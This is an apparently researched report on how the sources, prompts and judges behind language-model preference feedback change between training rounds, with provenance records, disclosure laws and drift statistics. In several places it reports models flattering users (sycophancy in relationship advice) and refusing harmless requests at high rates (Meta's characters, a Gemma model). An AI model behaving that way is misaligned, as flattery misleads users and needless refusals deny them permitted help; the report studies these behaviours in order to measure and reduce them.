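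He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested whether a language model could blend into a group of annotators. They replaced one person at a time with the model and measured how much the group's agreement changed. On film ratings, the change was small enough to count as equivalent (p = 0.004). On a PolitiFact dataset, they could not establish equivalence (p = 0.155), though this does not prove that the model would stand out.

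One possible check for annotators who submit a model's choices as their own uses pairs of responses on which people usually disagree. Suppose an annotator agrees with a particular model on 38 of 40 such pairs. Someone whose own views matched the model's 75% of the time would score at least 38 about once in a thousand tries. The check only works for models that the developer tests, and in a large pool a few honest people will fail it. Very fast decisions and copying activity could be further evidence.

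### Estimating the hidden share

A detector can help estimate how common AI use is even if it often misjudges individual items. Let $f$ be the share of items it flags, $a$ its sensitivity (the share of AI items it catches) and $b$ its false-positive rate (the share of human items it wrongly flags). If $h$ is the true AI share, then $f = ah + b(1-h)$, which gives

$$h = \frac{f - b}{a - b}$$

If the detector flags 30% of items, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the estimated share of AI feedback is 0.20/0.70, or about 29%. If the false-positive rate is 15%, the estimate falls to 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. If it is 30%, the estimate is zero, because false positives alone would account for all the flagged items.

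Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, show how much real detectors vary. They used four OpenAI models to identify AI-written responses in seven surveys. Four of the surveys were from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any flags there were presumably false positives. The other three were from 2023 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues had no way to measure sensitivity, so the last column uses an assumed value of 80%.

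| Detector | Flagged in 2021 surveys | Flagged in 2023–24 surveys | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 54% | 30% |

The correction narrows the range from 31–56% to 30–41%, but it works only if the error rates from one survey apply to another. In one of the later surveys, GPT-4 flagged 32% of responses, which is below its average false-positive rate on the older ones, so the formula would give an impossible negative share. A developer should therefore measure false positives on its own task, using people it knows worked without AI.

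That measurement needs a reasonable number of items. If a detector wrongly flags 20 of 200 known human items, its false-positive rate is 10%, give or take about four percentage points. In the first example, this uncertainty alone would mean the hidden share could be anywhere from 24% to 32%.

The detector's sensitivity can also fall between rounds as newer models write in less recognisable ways. If it drops from 80% to 60% while the detector still flags 30% of items, the estimated share rises from 29% to 40%. A developer watching only the flagged share would see no change. Measures to prevent AI use can also lower sensitivity. Blocking copy and paste, for instance, discourages some people from using AI but removes one of the best signs of it.

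The estimated AI share of supposedly human labels can then be added, as a fraction of all feedback, to the declared AI share. Suppose a developer declares 20% of its feedback as AI in both rounds, while hidden AI use among the remaining labels grows from 10% to 29%. The actual AI share would rise from 28% to 43%. A decomposition based on the declared sources would attribute any resulting change in the verdicts to people judging differently.

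## Changes in where the prompts come from

If the prompts change, a developer can end up training a model with different values even with the same annotators, judge models and instructions. Judges cannot express a preference about assisted dying, for example, if no prompt in the batch mentions it. Prompts also determine whose problems the model learns to handle, since a batch written by office workers in Ohio will contain few of the questions that farmers in Nigeria would ask.

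The reward model will score any answer to any prompt, but on topics the batch leaves out, it has to extrapolate from whichever judged examples resemble the prompt. These scores may be unreliable, since the opinion experiments described earlier suggest that preferences carry over to new questions only in part.

Some topics raise questions of value much more often than others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. It found moderate or severe potential for this in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

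### More requests for advice, the same judgements

Suppose judges compare pairs of answers in which one agrees more with the user. They prefer that answer 45% of the time on information and technical questions and 65% of the time on requests for personal advice. Neither rate changes between rounds, but advice requests grow from 20% to 40% of the prompts.

| Prompts | Share in round one | Share in round two | Rate of preferring the agreeable answer |
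|---|---|---|---|
| Information and technical help | 80% | 60% | 45% in both rounds |
| Personal advice | 20% | 40% | 65% in both rounds |
| All prompts | 100% | 100% | 49% → 53% |

Responses that agree with the user now win most comparisons, although annotators judge each type of prompt as they did before. A Kitagawa decomposition would attribute the entire four-point increase in these responses' win rate to the change in the mix of prompts, but only if it separated the prompts by type.

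How much this changes the model depends on whether it learns the two kinds of prompt separately. If it does, the DPO formula gives the same result in both rounds. With β at 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the trained model would give the agreeable answer to 12% of technical questions and nearly all advice requests. If it learns only one general habit, the pooled rate determines the result, and the model would give the agreeable answer 40% of the time after training on the first round's data and 77% after training on the second's.

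Real models probably fall in between. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) offers some evidence that habits spread across topics. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on synthetic relationship scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. The new model was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, and it also improved on other kinds of personal guidance. Anthropic notes that much else changed between the two models, so the scenarios may not have caused the improvement.

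The mix of prompts affects test results as well as training. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships, which made up 12% of the total. If the relationship share doubled and the rates for relationship and other conversations stayed the same, the overall figure would rise to about 11% even though the model had not changed.

### Five sources of prompts

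| Source | Main attraction | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | The developer can request topics that rarely come up | Writers invent needs they may not have |
| User traffic | Real and current needs | Depends on who uses the product and allows training |
| Public chat logs | Free, and open to inspection | Users know that others will read them |
| Adversarial prompts | Expose failures | Make rare conflicts look common |
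| Generated prompts | Cheap, and easy to target | Reflect the generating model and its instructions |

Real user conversations seem to be more diverse than the prompts in standard annotated datasets. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found this when comparing them with two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2.

Public logs are a poor substitute for a developer's own traffic, however. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of WildChat users had only one conversation. ShareGPT contains only chats that people chose to share. Karnam and colleagues asked 300 regular ChatGPT users to donate their full histories and compared these with the logs of 300 of WildChat's heaviest users. The donors' conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for the WildChat users. Shorter conversations probably contain less of the pushback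 that makes a model give way. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not.

Adversarial prompts can make the same model's refusal rate look very different. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The last version wrongly refused about 20% of harmless requests from internal testers, some of whom were told to challenge it mildly, but under 5% of harmless requests in user traffic. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the paper describes the scoring method for user traffic as rule-based in one place and as a judge model in another.

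Generated prompts can be even less typical. *Who's in Charge?* had a model write 3,600 conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw out the harmful behaviour, and describes the result as "not representative of realistic usage". That is reasonable for a stress test, but if such a set were used as training data, someone would need to choose its weight deliberately, because its size doesn't reflect how often the situation arises.

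### Who shares data and who clicks

User traffic passes through at least one filter, user consent, before it becomes training data. In 2025, Anthropic changed its terms so that it could train on consumer chats unless users opted out. Previously, users had to opt in, as Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to choose, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who allowed training.

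The change probably brought in many people who would never have looked for the setting. It left out business customers and anyone using Claude through the API, so a programmer's prompts could be available from a personal account but not from an employer's. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the two groups of consumers differ. People with the most sensitive questions may be more likely to refuse, in which case the model would learn least from the conversations where its values matter most.

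Ratings filter the prompts a second time, because only some users give them. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions from users of a Chinese assistant who had agreed to share their logs, and found 65 clicks on "dislike", compared with 10,337 cases of users repeating a question. With so few clicks, small differences in who clicks have a large effect on the make-up of the ratings. If advice seekers make up 20% of users but rate twice as often as everyone else, they supply 33% of the ratings. Moving the rating button could change that share even if people keep asking the same things.

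Users also signal satisfaction differently by topic. They copy a useful answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, even one they enjoyed, according to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026). Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varied so much between purposes, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict the rating from the purpose instead of the quality of the answer.

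One remedy is to estimate satisfaction within each topic, then weight the topics by their share of all conversations instead of their share of the ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, show that this may not be enough, because even within a topic, unhappy users tend to rate more often than happy ones. In their simulations, the plain average of the ratings missed the true satisfaction rate by 25 to 43 points. Their best method missed by 4 to 13 points, but only when they supplied rough prior estimates of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Versions without those estimates missed by 22 to 33 points.

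Some products show a user two answers and ask which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) notes that users know their own questions best, but that a company can't insert test items or make users repeat a judgement. It proposes getting one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, then keeping the judgements of users who favour the stronger model often enough to seem attentive.

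This filter could change the mix of topics. Suppose the stronger model wins 70% of comparisons overall but only 55% on personal advice. A perfectly attentive user who asks only for advice would pick it 55% of the time. If the developer assumes the 70% rate for everyone, Cai and Li's formula would rate that user only a quarter as attentive as they are. The filter would then remove advice seekers because of their topic, even if they were attentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when win rates differ.

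*Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that high-risk topics had become more common. The rate of potentially distorting conversations had also risen within those topics, so the change in topics could not explain the whole increase. But the people giving ratings may have changed too. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people report them, and other kinds of conversation make up more of the sample. Potentially distorting conversations also received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average, so their growth would matter to anyone training directly on ratings.

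### How user prompts have changed

Non-work messages rose from 53% to 73% of ChatGPT's consumer traffic during a large OpenAI study, according to a summary by Harvard's D3 institute. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages while information seeking grew from 14% to 24%.

The 300 histories that Karnam and colleagues collected show a similar move towards personal matters. Conversations with GPT-4o were about half as likely to concern programming as those with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The share about health was 33% higher, and the share involving role-play was nearly three times as high. The donors were long-standing users from the US and four European countries, and the automatic topic labels were right only 70% of the time in a small check. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026),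 which uses Australian conversations from WildChat, also reports growth in reflective and personal topics.

The users have changed as well. About 80% of ChatGPT's early adopters were male, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that by early 2026, people with typically feminine names accounted for over half of ChatGPT's consumer usage. It is less clear how much this changes the topics of prompts. According to eDiscovery Today's summary, women ask more often for writing and practical guidance, and men for technical help. But in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, none of the differences between men and women remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

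This does not mean that developers now train mostly on personal conversations. OpenAI's consumer figures exclude its coding product, Codex, and some programmers may have moved there. Usage also differs between products. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, while software development accounted for about 40% of the Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?*. The categories do not match exactly, but if a developer changed how much it drew from each of two such products, its prompts could change more than they would from a year of shifting user habits.

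### How Meta selected prompts for its characters

Nie and colleagues describe Meta's unusually detailed rules for turning user traffic into training data. Meta first removed material that failed privacy and safety checks. It then converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar prompts and discarded near-duplicates. Finally, it used stratified sampling, which draws a set proportion from each category, to make the mix of prompts match either the original traffic or chosen targets.

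No character, however popular, could supply more than 3% of the conversations. At least 10% of the samples had to be the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter to users. Meta also tracked region, language, the user's purpose, conversation length, and the quality and difficulty of the prompt.

Such rules prevent one popular character from dominating the data, but they can also make the selected data look stable while the traffic changes. If a character grows from 3% to 15% of conversations, its share under the cap stays at 3%. Removing near-duplicates has a similar effect on common requests, since a question that thousands of people ask in almost the same words may remain only a few times. A developer would need the shares before and after selection to see either change.

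Selecting prompts at a later step can undo the balance. To find difficult prompts for reinforcement learning, Meta first looked for those whose answers received the lowest average reward. This over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold, because long conversations tended to score lower regardless of difficulty. The team switched to prompts whose sampled answers varied most in score. This fixed the problem but could over-represent the topics that the reward model scores most erratically.

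### Fresh prompts and a changing mix

Meta also tested whether recent prompts work better than old ones. It trained two copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic, and released both to randomly chosen users. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth, the average activity among people who used the product, and 1.6% higher engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people used it.

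This is good evidence that fresh prompts help a developer reach its target, at least for chat characters. It does not show that the model's values stayed the same, because people may talk longer to a model that is funnier, more flattering or more willing to take their side. Nie and colleagues tracked some aspects of tone, and these changed. The share of answers with a positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% between the first version and the fifteenth. The test also did not separate the effect of using recent prompts from the effect of changing the mix of prompts. The recent prompts may have worked better because they suited the current model, because they covered what users now wanted, or both.

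Training works best on situations that the current model encounters, but if developers collect these again for each round, the mix can shift as the users, the product and the consent rules change.

The model also influences the prompts it later receives. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. A prompt taken from the middle of a conversation also contains the model's earlier answers, and the next version may copy patterns from them. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from their reward model's input so that it could not reward them, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this rise to the model imitating earlier turns.

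The developer can partly solve this by collecting fresh prompts but holding the topic shares steady. In the advice example, counting each advice prompt half as much and every other prompt a third more would restore the old 80/20 mix and the 49% rate. But the developer would then be training for last year's users, and might reasonably prefer to let advice grow while checking how that affects the model. Holding the shares steady also would not correct for a change within a category, for example if people started asking a chatbot to settle family arguments and the developer filed those requests under "writing help".

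## What to record about each piece of feedback

A provenance record stores where a piece of feedback came from and how a person or model produced it. A developer needs to know the source of every judgement to calculate each source's share of the feedback. Recording this information when the feedback is collected is much easier than working it out later, when a vendor's contract may have ended and people may have forgotten which annotators used which guideline.

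### A minimal provenance record

| Field | Change that stays hidden without it |
|---|---|
| Annotator (a code that stays the same between rounds) and vendor | New people replace old ones, or one person does more of the work |
| Instruction version | New instructions look like a change of opinion |
| Interface, including the form and rating scale | A new form or scale changes how people answer |
| Date | Standards drift slowly, or a deadline leaves everyone rushed |
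| Prompt source and topic | Requests for advice replace technical questions |
| Answering model | Better answers make annotators look less decisive |
| Judge model, with its version and full prompt | A new judge or an edited rubric changes the verdicts |
| Filters, including what they removed | A rule removes more of one group's judgements |
| Training weight | A source gains influence without supplying more judgements |

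Instructions can cover which sources people may use as well as what makes a good answer. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the data vendor Surge AI gave people working on Anthropic's Claude a list of websites they could use, such as Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic, and a list of more than 50 to avoid, including The New York Times and Reddit. Moving a newspaper from one list to the other could change the viewpoints in the training data even if the same people did the work.

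Small differences between forms may matter too. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had six people classify 200 prompts. Two of them had a single field for marking a prompt as being for learning or research, and the other four had two fields. The six agreed less on this question than on any other. The question may just be hard, but the different forms could be part of the reason, and checking that requires knowing who used which form.

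A judge model's prompt can have several parts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for generating preference data, uses a shared instruction to return only a whole number from 1 to 5. It adds a separate rubric for each quality being judged, which can be instruction following, honesty, truthfulness or helpfulness. If the developer stored only the shared instruction, the records would not show a change to the honesty rubric.

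Lyu and Rahmani identify each version of their labelling set-up with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the set-up's contents. The code changes if even one character of those contents does. It covers the instructions, the model's files, its settings and the surrounding software. A fingerprint shows that something has changed but not what, so developers should also keep a full copy of each prompt. They can't fingerprint a model that another company hosts, because they can't see its files. The closest substitute is to have the model judge the same anchor set at regular intervals.

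The filter field is only useful if developers also keep a record of what they discarded. A third of the 3,020 prompts that Lyu and Rahmani started with came from collections of harmful requests. After they generated and labelled answers and selected pairs, those collections supplied only 73 of the 465 training pairs, or 16%. Someone who saw only the final pairs might think that few harmful prompts had been available.

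The record should also include failed judgements. In the test on 200 prompts, the labelling model returned a usable classification for 96%. All eight failures were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, where the model offered support instead of classifying the request. A pipeline that dropped failures without recording them would lose over a third of that group.

### Comparing two rounds on one page

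A developer can use these fields to summarise two rounds in a short table. The figures below are invented and assume 100,000 judgements in each round after filtering. Every judgement has a weight of 1 in round four. In round five, the developer triples the weight of judgements on generated safety prompts.

| | Round four | Round five, by count | Round five, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's annotators | 45% | 46% | 35% |
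| Vendor B's annotators | 25% | 23% | 19% |
| Judge model | 30% | 31% | 46% |
| User prompts | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Generated safety prompts | 30% | 30% | 56% |
| Judgements under new instructions (vendor B only) | 0% | 23% | 19% |
| Judgements on safety prompts removed by filters | 9% | 25% | – |

By count, no source's share has moved by more than two points. By weight, the judge model's share has risen from 30% to 46%, although nobody decided to rely on it more. In round five, it judged 21,000 of the 30,000 safety prompts but only 10,000 of the 70,000 user prompts. Tripling the weight of the safety prompts therefore increased its influence too:

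$$\frac{10{,}000 + 3 \times 21{,}000}{70{,}000 + 3 \times 30{,}000} = 45.6\%$$

Suppose the judge model prefers the more cautious answer 70% of the time and people prefer it 50% of the time. The weighted share of judgements favouring caution would then rise from 56% to 59%, but the share calculated from counts alone would stay at 56%.

The number of safety prompts stayed steady, but filters removed more of the judgements on them in round five than in round four. The developer collected 33,000 judgements in round four and 40,000 in round five, and kept 30,000 each time. If the judgements removed in round five came mostly from permissive annotators, the remaining ones would be stricter.

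A developer would need a separate table for each training stage and, for contested topics, a count of the pairs whose answers take opposite sides. They would also need a statistical test to tell whether a two-point change is more than chance.

### Labels that anyone can recompute

A provenance record shows who or what preferred an answer, but not why. For AI feedback, Lyu and Rahmani also store the steps that led to each label, which they call a recorded derivation.

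Their labelling model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, classifies each prompt by topic and marks whether it has an educational, historical or fictional framing, and whether it asks for a method or for step-by-step instructions. The model also marks whether each answer refuses, gives useful information, includes warnings or points to sources of help, but it does not choose between the answers directly.

Eight hand-written rules turn these attributes into a verdict on each answer. From best to worst, the possible verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The answer with the better verdict becomes the preferred one. If the verdicts are equal or no rule applies to one of the answers, the pair gets no label.

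One prompt in their data asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. The first answer gives examples and the second is a refusal. The model classified the topic as harmless, so under the rules the first answer counts as helpful compliance and the second as an unjustified refusal. Anyone who disagrees with the label can point to the attribute, rule or ranking they would change.

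Lyu and Rahmani recomputed all 465 labels from the stored attributes without running the language model again, and also reproduced the decisions to leave out 16 other pairs. This is strong evidence that nobody altered the labels after the rules produced them, but it doesn't show that the labels were right.

Suppose a student asks, for a chemistry class, why some reactions are dangerous. Under the rules, a useful answer should beat a refusal. If the model wrongly records that the student asked for step-by-step instructions, the refusal counts as "justified" and the answer as "harmful", which reverses the label. Recomputing the label from that record will give the same wrong result.

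This kind of mistake looks common. Of the prompts Lyu and Rahmani could score, the model marked 73 as asking for step-by-step instructions, while most raters saw such a request in only 30. Lyu and Rahmani did not measure how often these mistakes reverse a label, and the raters often disagreed.

The rules can also mislabel an answer even when its attributes are correct. For example, if someone asks how to do something dangerous and an answer offers a safe alternative without refusing, the rules can label that answer harmful because they don't distinguish safe information from dangerous information.

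Lyu and Rahmani also tested how much the labels depend on which model classifies the prompts. Switching to GLM-4.5-Air reversed 46 of the 465 labels and left 10 pairs unlabelled. A Mistral model reversed 40 and left 29 unlabelled.

Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the model. When the original Llama model judged answers directly, using a written version of the rules, it reversed 93 of the 443 labels that could be compared. Lyu and Rahmani then trained Gemma-4-12B-it on each set of labels with DPO. Gemma refused 40.5% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts after training on the rule-based labels, and 45.6% after training on the direct judgements. They detected no difference in refusals of toxic prompts.

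A record containing only the labelling model's name would have been identical for both sets. The result shows that how a developer uses a judge can affect the next model even if the judge stays the same. It comes from a single trained model and an exploratory comparison, and it does not show which labels were better.

Human judgements are not derived this way. A developer could ask annotators to fill in the same attributes, but this would take longer, and the attributes they marked might not be their real reasons for choosing.

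### Documentation standards and disclosure laws

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet describes why and how people made a dataset, what it contains and how others should use it. The same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data, which also describe the annotators.

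Both usually describe a finished dataset as a whole, so to see changes between rounds, a developer would have to write a new one each round and include shares and versions. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a format that software can check, with fields for who annotated the data and whether they had detailed instructions. The second field is true or false, so it would stay "true" even if the developer completely rewrote the instructions.

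Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including post-training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) counts AI feedback as synthetic data. Developers name the models that produced it, and describe human labels in a short free-text answer. The notice explicitly does not require the exact mix of sources, and developers report the amount of text only in three broad ranges, the largest being "more than 10 trillion tokens".

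OpenAI's public summaries of its training data reveal little about feedback. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and its equivalents for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra describe human-made data in the same words. They state that OpenAI and its vendors create data, for example with experienced professionals, but not how many preference judgements came from people. The sections on synthetic data differ only in the OpenAI models they name, so readers can tell that the generating model changed, but not whether those models wrote answers or judged them.

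Developers must update a summary, normally every six months, when they train a released model on new data that change the summary's content. But new data that fit the existing description may not change the content, and each OpenAI summary already applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws, lists twelve things developers must disclose, including the sources or owners of datasets, the types of labels, and the dates of collection and first use. Developers must post this information before each new release or substantial modification, which can include retraining. If they listed each dataset separately, the dates could show that they had added one.

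Training data disclosures under California Civil Code Section 3111 can be very vague in practice, since the law requires only a "high-level summary" and allows general ranges for the number of data points. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named specific datasets in its disclosure. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers its systems as a whole and mentions data from users, human trainers and synthetic sources.

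The law also defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with similar statistical characteristics. Answers written by a model may fit that definition, but it is less clear that a judge model's verdicts do. In the invented example above, the developer could probably publish the same EU and California disclosures for both rounds, even though the judge model's share of the weight rose from 30% to 46%.

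### Privacy, secrecy, cost and false entries

Annotators may reasonably object to a lasting record of their judgements. A pseudonym offers little protection if the record also lists a small country, an unusual job and political views. Over several rounds, the record could also become a profile of what one person thinks about abortion or immigration. Vendors can keep the key that links pseudonyms to names, and developers can store broad groups instead of personal details. But broad groups can hide changes within them, and returning annotators will look like new annotators if a vendor issues new pseudonyms with every contract. Pseudonyms that last for a few rounds and then expire would be a sensible compromise.

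Vendors may not want developers to know who their annotators are, since a developer could hire them directly. If a vendor supplies only each group's shares and rates, the developer can still use the Kitagawa formula, but has to trust those figures and can't regroup the annotators later.

Developers have their own reasons for secrecy, but they can keep detailed records for internal use without revealing them to competitors. xAI, for example, argues that its training datasets are trade secrets, valuable because they are not public, as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. Whatever the outcome of its suit, this argument is against publishing such information. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's disclosure law, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses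 Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). An appeals court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

Storage costs very little. At 200 bytes per judgement, the nine fields for all 1.4 million Llama 2 comparisons would take up less than 300 megabytes. Staff time costs more, because every vendor has to use the same codes and someone has to issue a new version number whenever a guideline changes. A developer with little time could start with the fields its own software can fill in, such as the date, answering model, judge model, filters and training weight.

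False entries are harder to deal with. An annotator can lend an account to a friend or submit a chatbot's verdict, and a vendor can pass work to a subcontractor. The record then looks complete but is wrong. Automatic entries are harder to fake than typed ones, and payment records, repeated items and estimates of undeclared AI use can expose some false claims. None of these will reliably catch a vendor that is trying to deceive its customer.

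Developers can at least mark which entries they have checked and which they have taken on trust. They should also allow "unknown" as an entry. When Lyu and Rahmani's model failed to classify a prompt, they recorded the failure instead of filling in default values. A developer that treated missing vendor names the same way would notice if the share marked "unknown" grew from 2% to 15%. If its software instead filled the gaps with "vendor A", that vendor would seem to have taken on more work.

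## Comparing a new batch with earlier ones statistically

A provenance record can show a developer that vendor A supplied 45% of one round's judgements and 46% of the next. Developers use statistical tests to check whether a difference like this is larger than the ordinary variation between two batches from an unchanged source. Comparing recorded shares takes seconds. Comparing texts takes more work, and changes in verdicts are the hardest to detect because someone has to judge the same items again.

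### Recorded shares

Suppose a developer sorts user prompts into technical help, writing and personal advice. Their shares were 50%, 30% and 20% in one round and 35%, 30% and 35% in the next. The chi-square test compares the observed count $O$ in each category and round with the count $E$ expected if both rounds had the same mix:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E}$$

With 1,000 prompts per round, the combined mix would give 425 technical prompts in each round, instead of 500 and 350. The sum over all six counts is 67, a value that would almost never occur by chance. With 40 prompts per round and the same shares, the sum is 2.7, and a value at least that large would occur by chance 26% of the time. The result therefore depends on batch size as well as the size of the change.

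The population stability index (PSI) measures only the size of the change. Banks use it to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people whose data went into a credit model. If $q_j$ is the old share of category $j$ and $p_j$ the new one,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Technical prompts contribute −0.15 × ln(0.35/0.50) = 0.053, writing contributes nothing, and advice contributes 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.084. The total is about 0.14.

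The usual thresholds come from credit scoring. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule proposed by Lewis, which treats values below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2. Under either rule, the change in the example is minor, although the share of advice prompts has nearly doubled. Neither rule was designed to predict how a language model's values would change.

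A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the number of records and categories. With 100 equally common topics and 1,000 prompts per round, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.2. The index is also infinite if a category is empty in one round, which happens whenever a new vendor is added. Replacing the zero with a tiny share doesn't help much, because the result then depends on the share chosen. A new vendor with 20% of the feedback adds 1.05 to the index if the developer sets its old share to 0.1%, and 1.52 if the developer sets it to 0.01%. Reporting new sources separately is clearer.

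Du Pisanie and colleagues also suggest a simpler measure, the overlap between two mixes, which is the sum of the smaller share in each category. Here it is 35% + 30% + 20% = 85%. Both the overlap and the PSI work with shares that include training weights, but the standard chi-square test needs plain counts.

### Differences in the text

Prompts can change a great deal within a category. To detect this, a developer can convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures whether texts from the same round are more alike than texts from different rounds:

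$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{s}_{\text{old, old}} + \bar{s}_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,\bar{s}_{\text{old, new}}$$

Each $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity between two different texts. If this average is 0.60 within each round and 0.55 between rounds, the result is 0.10. To see whether chance could explain this, the developer shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates the result each time. If only three of 1,000 shuffles produce a result of 0.10 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing two full batches of 10,000 texts would take about 200 million similarity calculations, so developers would normally use a sample.

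Another method, described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), is to train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones. The developer trains it on half of the texts and tests it on the rest. If the two rounds don't differ, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 1,000 test items, 53% accuracy is already statistically significant. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out two drawbacks: the texts used for training can't also be used for testing, and counting only right and wrong answers makes the test less sensitive.

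The classifier's main advantage is that its results are easy to inspect. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) suggests looking at the items it most confidently identifies as new, which also helps to spot harmless differences. The paper's methods found a difference between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Many of the images the classifier ranked as most distinctive were sixes, which tilted slightly to the right in the training set, a real but harmless difference. With feedback data, a classifier could similarly reach near-perfect accuracy because a new vendor's software adds a greeting to every prompt.

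### Changed verdicts on unchanged items

None of these tests would detect a change in verdicts if the prompts and answers stayed the same. If annotators judged the same 1,000 pairs again and reversed 200 verdicts, the topic shares and embeddings would be identical, and a classifier could do no better than chance at identifying which round a text came from. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) therefore tests separately for changes in the inputs, in the labels, and in the labels given to the same inputs.

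If the classifier saw only the winning answers, it would detect some reversals, but it would also detect any change in the prompts or the answering model. An anchor set avoids this problem because judges evaluate the same fixed items in every round, so a change in the results must come from the judges, their instructions or chance. If the developer has also replaced some annotators, it can compare results within each annotator group, or use the Kitagawa decomposition to separate the effect of the new mix of annotators from the effect of changed judgement.

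Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this with AI judges on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of answers with human ratings. In simulated streams of 1,200 answers, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the average score by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five answers, the monitor detected the replacement in nearly every run. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 answers, it did so in only 7% of runs.

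The average score on an anchor set can also mislead. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score proposals for machine learning research. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so these changes partly cancelled out in the average. Mistral Small 3.2 also looked more lenient than its predecessor, but only because it gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

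A uniform rise in scores would not affect GRPO, but a change like Gemma's could alter which answers it rewards. A judge that gave every answer the same score would provide no training signal. Zhang and Yang recommend calibrating the new judge's scores in the first case, rescoring items or keeping the old judge in the second, and not using the new judge in the third. They propose an audit of about 200 judge calls to tell which case applies.

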